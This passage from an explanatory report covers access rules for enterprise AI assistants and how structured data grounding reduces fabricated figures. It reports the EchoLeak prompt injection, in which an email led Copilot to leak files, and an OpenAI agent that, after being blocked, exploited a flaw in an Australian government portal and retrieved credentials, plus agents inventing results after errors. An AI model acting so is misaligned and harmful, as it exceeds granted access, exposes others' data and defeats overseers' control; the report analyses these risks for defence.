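In the example, this method selects the model for all staff, which is not trained on the engineers' 3,000 specialised documents, though these may have been the reason for fine-tuning. An administrator can get the engineers' model by naming the engineers as the intended users or by requiring at least 4,000 documents. Bhatt and colleagues suggest giving more weight to important documents or people as a future extension. If an engineer later loses permission to read one of the 5,000 documents, under the rule the company must withdraw the whole model from that engineer or train a new one.

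If the assistant can retrieve only documents that every participant can read, the amount excluded depends on how much their permissions overlap. Suppose Alice can read 10,000 documents and each of her colleagues can read a random half of them. With one colleague in the conversation, the assistant can use about 5,000 documents, with two about 2,500, and with four about 625. Real permissions are not random. Members of one team can usually read much the same files, so the rule would exclude little, but in a conversation between departments it could exclude most of the useful material.

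The rule is most limiting when the assistant replies to people outside the company. If a customer emails to ask where order 5512 is, the assistant needs the order record, which the customer has no permission to open. The rule would allow the answer if the company gave customers permission to see their own orders. Otherwise, an assistant that replies on its own has to leave the record out.

Bhatt and colleagues allow the assistant to use a restricted document when a person reviews the reply and explicitly agrees to the use of that document. Approving the finished draft is not enough, because a reviewer can miss confidential information in an ordinary-looking sentence. However, staff who receive requests for consent all day may approve them without much thought.

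A more basic objection is that the rule equates permission to know a fact with permission to open the document containing it. A recruiter may tell an applicant the salary for a job without letting the applicant open the pay file, and employees make many such decisions every day. The rule blocks these legitimate disclosures along with the harmful ones. It also cannot stop Bob from forwarding what he received, and a check made when the assistant edits a shared document does not cover people who gain access later.

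Bhatt and colleagues do not measure how many documents companies lose under the rule or how much worse the answers become. They also have a commercial interest, since their employer sells a product based on the method. The case for the rule is strong where a leak would be very damaging and the participants share most of their permissions. For a customer-service assistant, the rule probably needs many exceptions or much finer permissions.

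### Prompt injection

Prompt injection can make an assistant leak private files because the model receives everything as text and cannot reliably separate material to summarise from instructions to follow. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider's email make the assistant pass on data from the recipient's files without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. Bhatt and colleagues argue that filters will always miss some malicious messages, but that the every-participant rule keeps private files out of a reply to someone who could not open them. This works only if the software counts the outsider as a participant. When Alice asks the assistant a question for her own use and its search retrieves the outsider's email, she may appear to be the only participant.

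### An agent that goes beyond its access

In the routes above, the system discloses information it could already read. An agent can also break into a system that nobody gave it access to. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent did this to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website that publishes figures from the country's public health insurance scheme.

Anthony Albanese explained in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) that OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicine. The model was repeatedly blocked and tried other ways to get the information. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal at around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian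 time. The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

The portal let anyone request statistics without an account. OpenAI later told the government that the model had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through this public interface. The model ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server, according to a company statement quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). The company had found no evidence that the model reached medical records. It also reported that agent activity had affected the websites of three other Australian government agencies, without access to sensitive records.

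The known loss of confidential information was therefore small, though credentials can be more dangerous to lose than statistics because they may give access to other systems. In its first email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but it later said publicly that they were among the things retrieved.

OpenAI was slow to notice and report the breach. A spokesperson cited in Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) said the company learned of it in August while reviewing "misaligned model activity". Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but its email to Services Australia arrived only on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach. The company sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, and agency staff found it the next day. In *How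 we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models had accessed government sites in unauthorised ways and that it should have responded better.

The every-participant rule would not have prevented this, because it covers only what software passes to a model. Here the agent itself crossed the portal's boundary between public and internal files, through a flaw in the server. Nobody had asked it to break in, and the published accounts contain no indication that it acted on a fabrication. It had a legitimate research task, an internet connection and enough skill to find the flaw.

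### How often it happens

The available figures come mostly from companies that sell security products, and they measure different things. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), based on research by the Ponemon Institute, covered 600 organisations, all of which had suffered a data breach of some kind. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, but this is not the rate among organisations in general. Of the organisations that reported an AI breach, 97% said they had lacked proper access controls for AI. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many organisations with no AI breach also lacked such controls.

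The security company Varonis examined the systems of 1,000 organisations for its 2025 *State of Data Security Report* and found that 99% had sensitive data exposed to AI tools. This figure covers data that an assistant could reach, whether or not it has shown that data to anyone. The finding is consistent with the problem of overly broad permissions, but a company would count whether it had one badly shared folder or thousands.

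In August 2024 The Register reported an informal count by Jack Berkowitz, chief data officer of the security company Securiti. Of more than 20 chief data officers he had spoken to, about half had switched off Copilot or severely restricted it because it summarised information that staff could technically open but should not have seen. The sample was small and not random.

The figures on agents that go beyond their access come from the developers. Information Age reports that OpenAI's retrospective review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and the company has disclosed four affected Australian government sites. Dividing the number of sites by the number of runs would not give a useful rate, because many of those runs may have given the agent no chance to reach an outside system, and the review may have missed some that did.

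Academic research does little to fill the gap. Bodea and colleagues found that many papers on retrieval systems discuss leakage, but few state explicitly which kind they are trying to prevent. An organisation could measure its own leakage rate by recording which documents went into each answer and who received it, then checking a sample of those records against the access lists. This would reveal leaks through a search account with too much access and leaks to other participants, but not leaks caused by permissions that were wrong from the start.

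## How does grounding in structured data work, and how much fabrication does it prevent?

An organisation's own figures are rarely in a language model's training data, so a model that answers from memory can only guess them. If the figures are in a database, the model can write a query to fetch them. Most business databases accept queries in SQL, a formal language for selecting, combining and adding up the rows of tables. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, describe a process with three steps:

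1. The model reads the question and a description of the tables, and writes a query.
2. The database runs the query and returns the result.
3. The model reads the result alongside the question and writes the answer.

If someone asks how many orders the company received in 2023, the model might write:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE year = 2023
```

The database counts the matching rows and returns a number, which the model puts into a sentence. Ordinary software does the counting, so the count is as reliable as the records. The model can still write a query that does not match the question or an answer that does not match the result, and some of the agents Gurram tested wrote an answer before any result had arrived. Developers can reduce the risk of a mismatched answer by showing the database's result next to the model's sentence. A wrong query is harder to spot, and most of the research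 is about preventing one.

### Why pasted text fails for totals

Retrieval-augmented generation, which adds passages from documents to the model's input, works well when one passage contains the answer. To calculate a total or an average, the model needs every relevant record, but the search returns only a fixed number of passages.

Koshorek, Granot and colleagues (2025), in *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions*, give an example using 22 Wikipedia pages, each about a football World Cup. Asked for the average number of goals per tournament, the model received figures for only 13 tournaments from the search. It correctly divided their total of 1,739 goals by 13 and answered 133.8, but the average across all 22 tournaments was 123.64.

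They also generated pages for 350 imaginary hotels, with 193 questions that required comparing hotels or adding up their figures. The search returned 40 passages, so the model never saw more than 40 hotels, and it answered 33% of the questions correctly. Retrieving more passages brings in irrelevant text and soon exceeds the amount a model can read at once, according to *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026).

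In their alternative, a model read every page in advance and filled in one table row for each hotel. The system then answered questions by running SQL on the table. It got 90% right when the researchers had chosen the columns and 52% when a model had chosen them. On questions about companies' financial reports, the version with model-chosen columns got 23% right, compared with 60% for pasted text. In one column, the model had recorded both a million and a billion as "1". Queries can't correct wrong values in the table.

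### Telling the model what the data mean

Even an accurate table seldom explains the business terms that people use in their questions. Organisations record those meanings in several ways.

An insurer could use a knowledge graph to record which agent sold each policy, as a relationship between the policy and the agent. The graph's ontology formally defines which kinds of entity exist and which relationships can connect them. For example, it might specify that "sold by agent" always runs from a policy to an agent. The insurer does not have to move its data into a new database, because software can translate queries on the graph into SQL queries on the existing tables.

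A semantic layer is an approved set of definitions that specifies how to compute terms such as "revenue" from database tables. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In one, the model reads the definitions in a document along with the question, and may misapply them. In the other, the model only names the approved terms, and software enforces their definitions by compiling the terms into SQL with fixed rules.

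### Four orders and a question about revenue

Suppose a shop received four orders in March:

| Order | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 5511 | €120 | delivered |
| 5512 | €80 | cancelled |
| 5513 | €200 | delivered |
| 5514 | €50 | cancelled |

A manager asks an assistant for the revenue in March. The finance department does not count cancelled orders, so the right answer is €320. The assistant's answer depends on what it has to work with:

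| What the model has | What it does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only its training | Produces a plausible figure | €12,400, say |
| The bare table | Adds up the amounts | €450 |
| The definition as text | Writes a query that leaves out cancelled orders | €320, if it applies the definition correctly |
| The compiled definition | Requests "revenue" for March, and software writes the query | €320 |

The manager might notice that €12,400 is absurd for such a small shop. The €450 is harder to catch because the query ran without an error and all four orders are real. It is still fabricated output, because the records show that orders came to €450 but not that revenue did. A capable model might guess that cancelled orders don't count, but it could not work out from this table whether finance also leaves out sales tax.

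Even with the written definition, the model can get a detail wrong. If it writes the filter with the American spelling "canceled", the database finds no matching orders to exclude and returns €450 without an error. Compiling the definition prevents this, because the software inserts the same filter every time. If the manager asks for profit, which nobody has defined, the software returns an error.

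Two kinds of mistake are still possible with a compiled definition. The model may request the wrong term, such as "order value" when the manager meant revenue. Finance may also have approved a faulty definition, which would make every answer based on it wrong in the same way.

### The insurance experiments of 2023 and 2024

In an early comparison, researchers at the software company data.world asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, 43 questions about insurance data (Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob, 2023, *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*). Some required a simple list, such as all claims with their dates, and others a calculation, such as the total loss on each policy. The data consisted of 13 tables, each with a few invented rows.

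In one condition, GPT-4 received the definitions of the tables and wrote SQL. In the other, it received an ontology and wrote queries in SPARQL, a standard language for knowledge graphs. Software then translated those queries into SQL for the same tables. An answer counted as right if it matched the result of an expert's query. GPT-4 was right 16.7% of the time with the table definitions and 54.2% of the time with the knowledge graph.

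In its incorrect SQL queries, GPT-4 made up column names, filtered for values that were not in the data and joined tables in ways that did not fit the database. In its incorrect graph queries, it usually chose real relationships but skipped a step between two entities or reversed a relationship's direction.

Allemang and Sequeda (2024), in *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, used this pattern to catch mistakes with a program that compared each query with the ontology before the database ran it. For example, if GPT-4 had reversed "sold by agent", so that the relationship ran from the agent to the policy, the program detected the conflict and described it in a sentence. GPT-4 then used this description to rewrite the query. After three unsuccessful repairs, the system returned "unknown".

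With the check and repairs, 72.55% of answers were right, 8% were "unknown" and 19.44% were wrong. The table gives rounded percentages for each group of questions. "Few tables" means a question needed at most four tables.

| Questions | Tables only: right | Knowledge graph: right | Graph with check: right | Graph with check: unknown | Graph with check: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, few tables | 26 | 71 | 77 | 13 | 10 |
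| Calculation, few tables | 37 | 67 | 75 | 6 | 19 |
| Simple, many tables | 0 | 36 | 76 | 3 | 20 |
| Calculation, many tables | 0 | 39 | 61 | 8 | 31 |
| All | 17 | 54 | 73 | 8 | 19 |

When the final system gave an answer, it was wrong about 21% of the time, compared with 46% for the knowledge graph alone. The check finds only queries that contradict the ontology, so it passes a query that follows every relationship correctly but answers a different question from the one asked. It may also reject a correct query.

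Sequeda and colleagues were surprised to find no invented relationships in the graph queries they examined by hand. In the later experiment, about 4% of the problems the program found were relationships that the ontology did not contain, which suggests that the knowledge graph did not eliminate invented relationships.

These results do not isolate the effect of the graph format, because the ontology also explained connections that the table definitions left unclear. The 83% of answers that were wrong with the bare tables were also not all fabrications, because the scoring counted an answer as wrong if it gave a claim's internal identifier instead of its claim number. A user could easily have fixed that by asking for the right column.

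### Fewer invented names, but still many wrong answers

A test of LinkedIn's in-house system for querying company data measured fabrication more directly. The system uses a knowledge graph containing table descriptions, past queries and business terms. Dave and colleagues report that about 23% of answers referred to non-existent tables or columns when the system had only table definitions, compared with about 1% when it had the full graph. The share of answers that were right or nearly right rose from about 9% to about 48%.

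More than half of the answers were therefore still wrong, even though almost none contained an invented name. An invented column is one of the less dangerous fabrications because the database rejects the query and the user gets an error, whereas a query that misuses real columns can return a wrong number without an error. Preventing failed queries may thus do little to prevent wrong answers. Agrawal and Indukuri (2026), in *Schema-First Retrieval*, cut failed queries from 15.6% to 6.2% with no significant rise in right answers.

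### Definitions the model reads

Rumiantsau and Fokeev of Cube, which sells semantic-layer software, tested the written form. They asked three models 100 questions about a retailer's sales, stock and returns. Each model answered every question once with the definitions of all 25 tables and once with a short document by an analyst added. The document explained which table to use for which question, how to calculate measures such as return rate, and what oddities to expect in the data. The models had one attempt at each answer and could not look at the data first.

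One question dropped out because its reference query was too large to run. The results for the other 99 were:

| Model | Right with tables only (%) | Right with document (%) | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5 | 67.7 | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5 | 68.7 | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5 | 68.7 | 27 | 4 |

The gains of 17 to 23 percentage points are too large to attribute to chance. For Claude Opus 4.7, the result changed on 27 questions. If the document had made no difference, each change would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 5 would have had a probability of

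$$2 \times \frac{1}{2^{27}} \sum_{i=0}^{5} \binom{27}{i} \approx 0.0015$$

A better model would not have been enough to prevent the mistakes that the document corrected, because the table definitions lacked the information needed to avoid them. One table recorded the stock of each product in each shop once a day. Without the document, models often added up all the days and reported stock about a thousand times too high. The data ended in December 2009, but some queries calculated "last quarter" from the current date and found nothing. The three models also performed about equally well in each condition, so the document mattered far more than the choice of model.

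Even with the document, about a third of the answers were wrong. Many of the questions answered wrongly involved calculations the document did not define, such as percentiles and correlations, and others required long queries in which a small slip changed the result. Rumiantsau and Fokeev did not count plausible wrong numbers separately from visible failures, so their experiment does not show how many of the wrong answers would have misled a user.

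The results are also uncertain because Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, including its own. It scored both conditions, so any favouritism should have affected the gain less than the absolute scores.

### Definitions that software compiles

The software company dbt Labs sells a compiled semantic layer. In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, two of its employees, Ganz and Perigaud (2026), tested it on 11 of data.world's insurance questions, running each one 20 times. The model either wrote SQL directly or named approved measures and categories, from which the software built the query.

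Three of the 11 questions required joining more tables than the software could handle, so Ganz and Perigaud added three combined tables with matching definitions and reran the test. The models that wrote SQL could also use these additions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Sonnet 4.6, direct SQL | Sonnet 4.6, compiled | GPT-5.3 Codex, direct SQL | GPT-5.3 Codex, compiled |
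|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tables, 8 questions covered | 62.5 | 100 | 51.2 | 100 |
| Original tables, 3 questions not covered | 70.0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Original tables, all 11 | 64.5 | 72.7 | 64.5 | 72.7 |
| With combined tables, all 11 | 90.0 | 98.2 | 84.1 | 100 |

Direct SQL has improved a great deal since the company's 2023 test of the same 11 questions, when GPT-4 got 32.7% right this way. The combined tables raised the 2026 scores further, to 90.0% and 84.1%, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from tidier data and doesn't require a semantic layer.

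Ganz and Perigaud consider the type of failure more important than the scores. They write that failure looks like "a plausible but incorrect answer" with direct SQL, and like an error message with the semantic layer. On the three questions the semantic layer did not cover, the software could not build a query, so the user got no number. dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* explains that direct SQL will attempt any question, so its answers to these three were sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

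Ganz and Perigaud's further claim that the semantic layer never silently returns wrong data is too strong. The software is guaranteed to compute a measure as defined, but the model still has to choose the right one. Sonnet 4.6 failed in four of its 220 runs with the combined tables, and Ganz and Perigaud do not report whether those runs ended in an error message or a wrong number.

*Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) reports wrong answers and refusals separately. Ai ran 38 questions from the same insurance benchmark three times each. In his system, the model cannot name a table or column. It picks out words in the question, such as "agent" and "total premiums", and software returns a list of approved terms and permitted routes between tables. The model chooses from the list, and the software writes and checks the query.

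This prevents two mistakes that are easy to make in SQL. The insurance database uses one table to connect people to policies, with a code that marks each person as the holder, the selling agent or the underwriter. A query that omits the code mixes customers with staff. Other tables contain several rows per policy, so a careless join counts the same premium more than once. Ai's software adds the code automatically and totals each amount before combining it with other data.

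| Result over 114 runs with GPT-5.6 Luna | Direct SQL | Ai's system |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 78 | 113 |
| Right only by coincidence in the test data | 7 | 0 |
| Wrong | 29 | 0 |
| Refused | 0 | 1 |

This is the clearest evidence that compilation can replace wrong numbers with right answers or refusals. But the system could still give wrong answers, even though it gave none in this test. The three runs of each question are not independent, so the sample is better treated as 38 questions. If the system gave a wrong answer in at least one of three runs for 7.6% of comparable questions, a sample of 38 would still contain no such question about 5% of the time.

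Ai also cautions that he improved the system while looking at the benchmark questions and excluded six of the original 44 after seeing the results. With all 44 included, his system answered 38 questions correctly in every run, compared with 22 for direct SQL. His system received definitions that the direct SQL condition lacked, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from compiling them. *GROUND* (2026) addresses that question by comparing definitions given as text with definitions that software enforces.

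A third system uses compiled queries only as a guide. In *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon, 2026), the model sends short requests to a compiler and learns the correct column names and joins from the SQL that comes back. The model then writes the final query itself, so it can answer questions that the compiler cannot handle. With Gemini 3 Pro, the system solved 515 of 547 tasks (94%) in Spider2-snow, a public test based on large business databases. The researchers did not run Gemini 3 Pro without the semantic layer, so it is unknown how much the definitions contributed. Because the model writes the final query, a mistake can again produce a plausible but wrong number.

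### Why a refusal is safer to act on

In the three-factor accounting, a refusal is not a fabrication, so it adds nothing to the expected harm. In Ai's test, direct SQL gave a wrong result in 29 of 114 runs, or about 254 per 1,000 questions. If staff acted on half of those results, an organisation would take about 127 wrong actions per 1,000 questions. A system that refused at the rate Ai measured would leave about nine questions per 1,000 unanswered, and someone would have to find those answers another way.

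The difference matters even more when a program uses the answer. Suppose a program orders new stock whenever the assistant reports fewer than 50 units. If a wrong query returns 12, the program places an order, whereas if the assistant returns an error, a well-designed program stops and alerts someone.

Refusing has a cost when the model would have been right. Sonnet 4.6 answered 70% of the three uncovered questions correctly with direct SQL. If a right answer is worth one unit and a wrong one costs *w* units, the average value of letting it try is

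$$0.7 - 0.3w$$

This is positive only if *w* is below about 2.3. It may be lower than that for an analyst who is exploring sales trends and will check anything surprising, and far higher when a wrong figure would trigger a payment.

A semantic layer's refusal to answer does not prevent fabrication if the system then guesses. Ganz and Perigaud recommend the semantic layer where accuracy matters and direct SQL for exploratory questions that the layer does not cover. If an assistant switches to direct SQL without telling the user, the user is again exposed to plausible wrong numbers on the questions the layer could not answer. An agent may also respond to an error by inventing a result. A safer design labels every answer that did not come from an approved definition and prevents other programs from acting on it.

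### Who ran the tests

Many of these researchers work for companies that sell the kind of product they tested. Allemang and Sequeda say that the check-and-repair method is part of data.world's commercial software. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work at Cube, and Ganz and Perigaud work at dbt Labs. Kim and Yoon work for DAQUV, which developed the system they tested. Koshorek and colleagues work at AI21 Labs, an AI company.

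None of these companies' results comes from an independent evaluator. Ai lists no employer in his paper and uses a public benchmark, which makes his the closest to an independent test of compiled definitions, but he built the system he evaluated. LinkedIn built its system for its own staff and does not sell it, but it also measured its own work. Agrawal and Indukuri give university addresses, but they also tested their own method, which did not significantly increase correct answers.

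The numbers can be correct despite a commercial interest, which matters most in choices that affect the score, especially who writes the definitions and whether they have seen the questions. Ganz and Perigaud had a language model create the three combined tables so that the semantic layer could answer all 11 questions. The analyst who wrote Cube's document knew the data but had not seen the questions in their final form. Kim and colleagues warn that descriptions written with a test in mind can end up containing its answers. In ordinary use, people will ask questions that the people who wrote the definitions did not expect, so a compiled system will probably refuse more often than it did in these tests.

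The evidence is also narrower than the number of studies suggests, because data.world, dbt Labs and Ai all used the same insurance questions. These have been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen them in training. dbt Labs and Cube have published their questions and code, so an organisation can repeat the tests with its own model. To find out how often a system would mislead staff, the organisation would need to use its own data, have someone who did not write the definitions choose the questions, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

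## When does grounding in structured data fail to help?

Looking up a fact adds little if the model learned it in training. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) tested four OpenAI models on 150 to 200 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered alone and with facts from PrimeKG, a public knowledge graph of drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes. In the simpler of two methods, software found entities that resembled the question and added their neighbouring facts to the model's input. In the other, an agent wrote queries and revised any that failed or returned nothing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

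| Model | Alone | Simple search | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 71.3 | 69.3 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 92.0 |

None of the differences is significant, although the agent's queries returned data for 82% of the questions. In an earlier trial with only eight questions, the weakest model scored 25 points higher with the graph and the strongest scored 12.5 points lower. Those differences amounted to two questions and one question, and they disappeared in the larger test.

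Mandarapu and Kunkunuru then had the same agent query a graph of fictional drugs and diseases, which could not have been in any model's training data. The models answered 99% to 100% of questions correctly with the graph and 21% to 23% without it, which is about what guessing among four options would give.

A third test put both kinds of fact in one graph, with 24 textbook pairs of disease and drug and 80 invented ones. Without the graph, every model correctly answered all the questions about textbook pairs and between 22.5% and 32.5% of those about invented pairs. With the graph, every model answered all the questions correctly, as did a short program that looked up the answers without a language model.

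The models already scored 100% on the textbook half of the mixed test, so the graph could not have improved their scores there. The exam is more informative, because GPT-4.1-nano got 29% of the questions wrong and the graph still did not help. But exam questions describe a patient and ask for a judgement, so the model may have lacked the reasoning rather than the facts. The experiments therefore provide evidence that a graph can supply unknown facts, but weaker evidence about why it did not help with the exam.

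### New facts that a model can guess

Models can easily guess some facts that are newer than their training. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked about 13 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2026, after most of the models were trained. Without the graph, the models matched about 84% of the conditions to the right drug, because drug names follow international conventions. For instance, a name ending in "-drostat" suggests a treatment for high blood pressure. The clearest exception was pivekimab sunirine, a drug for a rare blood cancer, whose name gives no such clue. The models identified it in one of 12 attempts, while a graph lookup returned the right answer.

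A company's order numbers and account balances are more like the invented facts, since a model can seldom infer the values from their names. But the data doesn't have to be in a graph. In another test with 40 invented facts, pasting the source passage into the model's input produced 100% correct answers, as did extracting the fact into a graph first. Structured storage matters more for totals and comparisons.

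Both authors have email addresses at Samyama, whose graph engine they used. The exam result runs against the company's commercial interest, which makes it more believable. The result on invented facts supports the product, but one would expect it from any working lookup.

### Less fabrication, but few more right answers

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani, November 2026) seems to contradict the exam result. It concludes that grounding reduced hallucination in all five models tested. The models were asked 150 questions about five biomedical and neuroscience graphs. In one condition the model wrote a query and software ran it, and in the other the model answered from memory.

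The table below shows the hallucination rates without the graph. Sarabadani and colleagues report that the rates were lower with the graph but do not give the figures. They give the percentage of exactly right answers for each type of question, and the table shows the average of these percentages, weighted by the number of questions of each type.

| Model | Hallucination without graph (%) | Right without graph (%) | Right with graph (%) |
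|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7 | 83.6 | 89.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 15 | 74.1 | 77.6 |
| Qwen | 18 | 62.9 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3 | 22 | 64.4 | 65.0 |
| BioGPT | 30 | 52.3 | 56.1 |

The two studies mostly measured different things. Sarabadani and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a claim that was not in the graph, so a model answering from memory would be penalised for a true claim that the graph lacked. When the answer comes from a query, its facts are almost guaranteed to come from the graph, even if they are the wrong facts for the question. The multiple-choice exam did not measure unsupported claims.

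The gains in accuracy from the graph were small in both studies, at 0.6 to 6.1 points in the biomedical study and no more than 1.4 points on the exam. The somewhat larger biomedical gains are unsurprising, because Sarabadani and colleagues took their correct answers from the same graphs that the models queried. A perfect query would always have returned the correct answer, so the small gains suggest that many queries were wrong.

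### A valid query that answers a different question

A query can run without an error and return real data that do not answer the question. In the biomedical study, 96% of GPT-5.1's queries were valid, but only 91% returned the same result as the reference query. For BioGPT, a model trained on biomedical text, the figures were 89% and 63%, so at least a quarter of its queries ran but returned a different result.

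A single wrong clause in a query can produce a wrong answer. *TAHOE* (2026) gives the example of a query that ends in "LIMIT 1", which returns only one row, when the user wanted ties included. If two salespeople share first place, the manager sees only one of them. In an example from *SQLens* (2025), the generated query returned 0 when the right answer was 26, and a reader could easily mistake the 0 for a real result.

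*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) sorts 288 errors of this kind by type. Of these, 129 (45%) are wrong filters, 44 are wrong joins between tables and 31 are wrong calculations, such as sums. The rest involve grouping, ordering, combining results or choosing columns. Graph queries go wrong in similar ways. *KGVoyager* (2026) examines 156 cases in which a model failed the same question in all three attempts. About 31% were reasoning errors, such as choosing the wrong entity or leaving out a condition. Another 36% were almost all cases in which the agent stopped too early.

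Many systems show the model the database's error message and let it try again. This repairs queries that fail, but a query that runs produces no error message. In *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026), self-correction did not fix queries that ran but returned unintended results.

Testing can miss these errors too. A query that doesn't exclude cancelled orders still gives the right revenue in any month without cancellations. *ESQ-Bench* (2026) calls this "silent divergence" and looks for it by running the query on a second database, built so that the mistake changes the result. The reference queries used in testing may also be faulty. A human audit in *Certified Against Which Oracle?* estimated that they were faulty for 17.5% of 508 questions.

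### Three questions about Dublin

A program can also compare a query with the ontology before anyone uses the answer, as data.world did in the insurance experiment in which 72% of answers were right. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) tests how often such a program is wrong. It illustrates the possible outcomes with a small invented ontology in which only people have birth dates and no city is a person.

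| Question | What the model's query asks for | What the check does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was Dublin founded? | Dublin's birth date | Flags it, because a city cannot have a birth date | Catch |
| What is the population of Dublin? | Dublin's population | Flags it, because the ontology does not list "population" | False alarm |
| Who founded Dublin? | People born in Dublin | Passes it, because people can be born in cities | Miss |

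The first query would also have returned nothing when run, so a much simpler rule could have caught the error. The second query was correct. The third returns a list of real people who did not found Dublin, and no rule about kinds of entity can detect that.

### What the checks caught on UniProt

Orzechowski and colleagues ran their main experiment on UniProt, a public database of proteins. They compared ontologies from three sources:

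- Experts at UniProt wrote the curated ontology, which the researchers used as published.
- Software produced the data-derived ontology by recording which kinds of entity and relationship occur together in the data at least five times.
- Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the model-generated ontologies from a summary of the data. It wrote three with the real names and three with the names replaced by codes, so that it could not simply recall the published version.

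Seven models answered 210 questions three times each. Of their answers, 3,383 contained a query that the program could check, and about 15.5% of these were wrong. To test the checks on many more errors, the researchers also took correct queries and inserted 9,753 faults that changed the queries' answers. If a check flagged a model's answer, the model got one chance to revise it.

In the table, "caught" is the percentage of wrong answers or faulty queries that the check flagged, and "false alarms" is the percentage of correct ones that it flagged. "Fixed" is the share of flagged wrong answers that the retry corrected, and "spoiled" is the share of flagged correct answers that it made wrong.

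| Source of the check | Inserted faults: caught | Inserted faults: false alarms | Real answers: caught | Real answers: false alarms | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ontology, flag empty results | 79.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 15.4 | 0.0 |
| Curated | 60.1 | 15.0 | 18.9 | 16.8 | 28.3 | 1.0 |
| Data-derived | 75.6 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Model-generated, first | 54.5 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 11.4 | 24.2 |
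| Model-generated, second | 57.1 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 13.3 | 12.7 |
| Model-generated, third | 69.6 | 29.4 | 43.4 | 24.3 | 30.8 | 6.0 |
| Model-generated, names hidden | 55.2–56.4 | 1.2–1.3 | 5.0 | 1.8 | not run | not run |

The checks look far more effective when tested on inserted faults than on real answers. Most inserted faults made the query return nothing, which is easy to notice, but nearly all of the wrong answers that the models produced themselves came with plausible results.

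On real answers, 17.1% of the curated check's flags were on wrong answers, compared with 15.5% expected from random flagging, a difference that could be due to chance. The retries still produced a net gain of 23 right answers out of 3,383, fixing 28 and spoiling five, because the models usually kept a right answer when asked to reconsider. Telling the model exactly which rule it had broken was not shown to help more than the message "Please re-check your answer."

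A language model can also judge the question, query and answer together. This caught 40% of the wrong answers, about twice as many as the curated check, with a similar rate of false alarms. But when the models revised their answers in response to the judge's reasons, they corrected 40 wrong answers and made 83 correct ones wrong. A persuasive explanation of a nonexistent mistake may be more harmful than a terse one, though the experiment did not test this directly.

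### Why the checks were wrong

Most of the false alarms that two annotators examined arose because the ontology lacked a term used in the data, like "population" in the Dublin example. Most of the others arose because the program treated missing information as a violation. Published ontologies can also contradict their own data. UniProt's ontology defines one property as decimal, but all 139 of its values are whole numbers.

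The problem was worse on a private graph of nearly a billion facts. For the six models with enough answers to compare, the curated check flagged 56% to 73% of correct answers. After an expert spent three hours matching the ontology's terms to those in the data, the false-alarm rates rose to between 70% and 85%.

The curated, data-derived and hidden-name ontologies caught none of the 245 inserted faults that changed only a query's meaning, for example by requesting the largest value instead of the smallest. Most of the missed errors in real answers involved following the wrong relationships or applying the wrong filter, and an ontology permits both.

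Orzechowski and colleagues also rebuilt data.world's check from its published rules. With all eight rules, the rebuilt check flagged 88% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones. An ontology for the small insurance database is probably much easier to keep complete, so the earlier result is weak evidence of how the check would perform on a large graph with an ontology written for other purposes.

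The new study also has limits. The data-derived ontology had an advantage because the researchers built it from the same data they then checked. The questions followed seven templates, and the models did much worse on questions written by people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered only 12% of 170 such questions about UniProt correctly. On these questions, the curated check flagged 34% of its wrong answers and 12% of its right ones, which was better than chance. A check is more useful when the model is often wrong, so an organisation would have to test the check on its own questions.

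### A missing record

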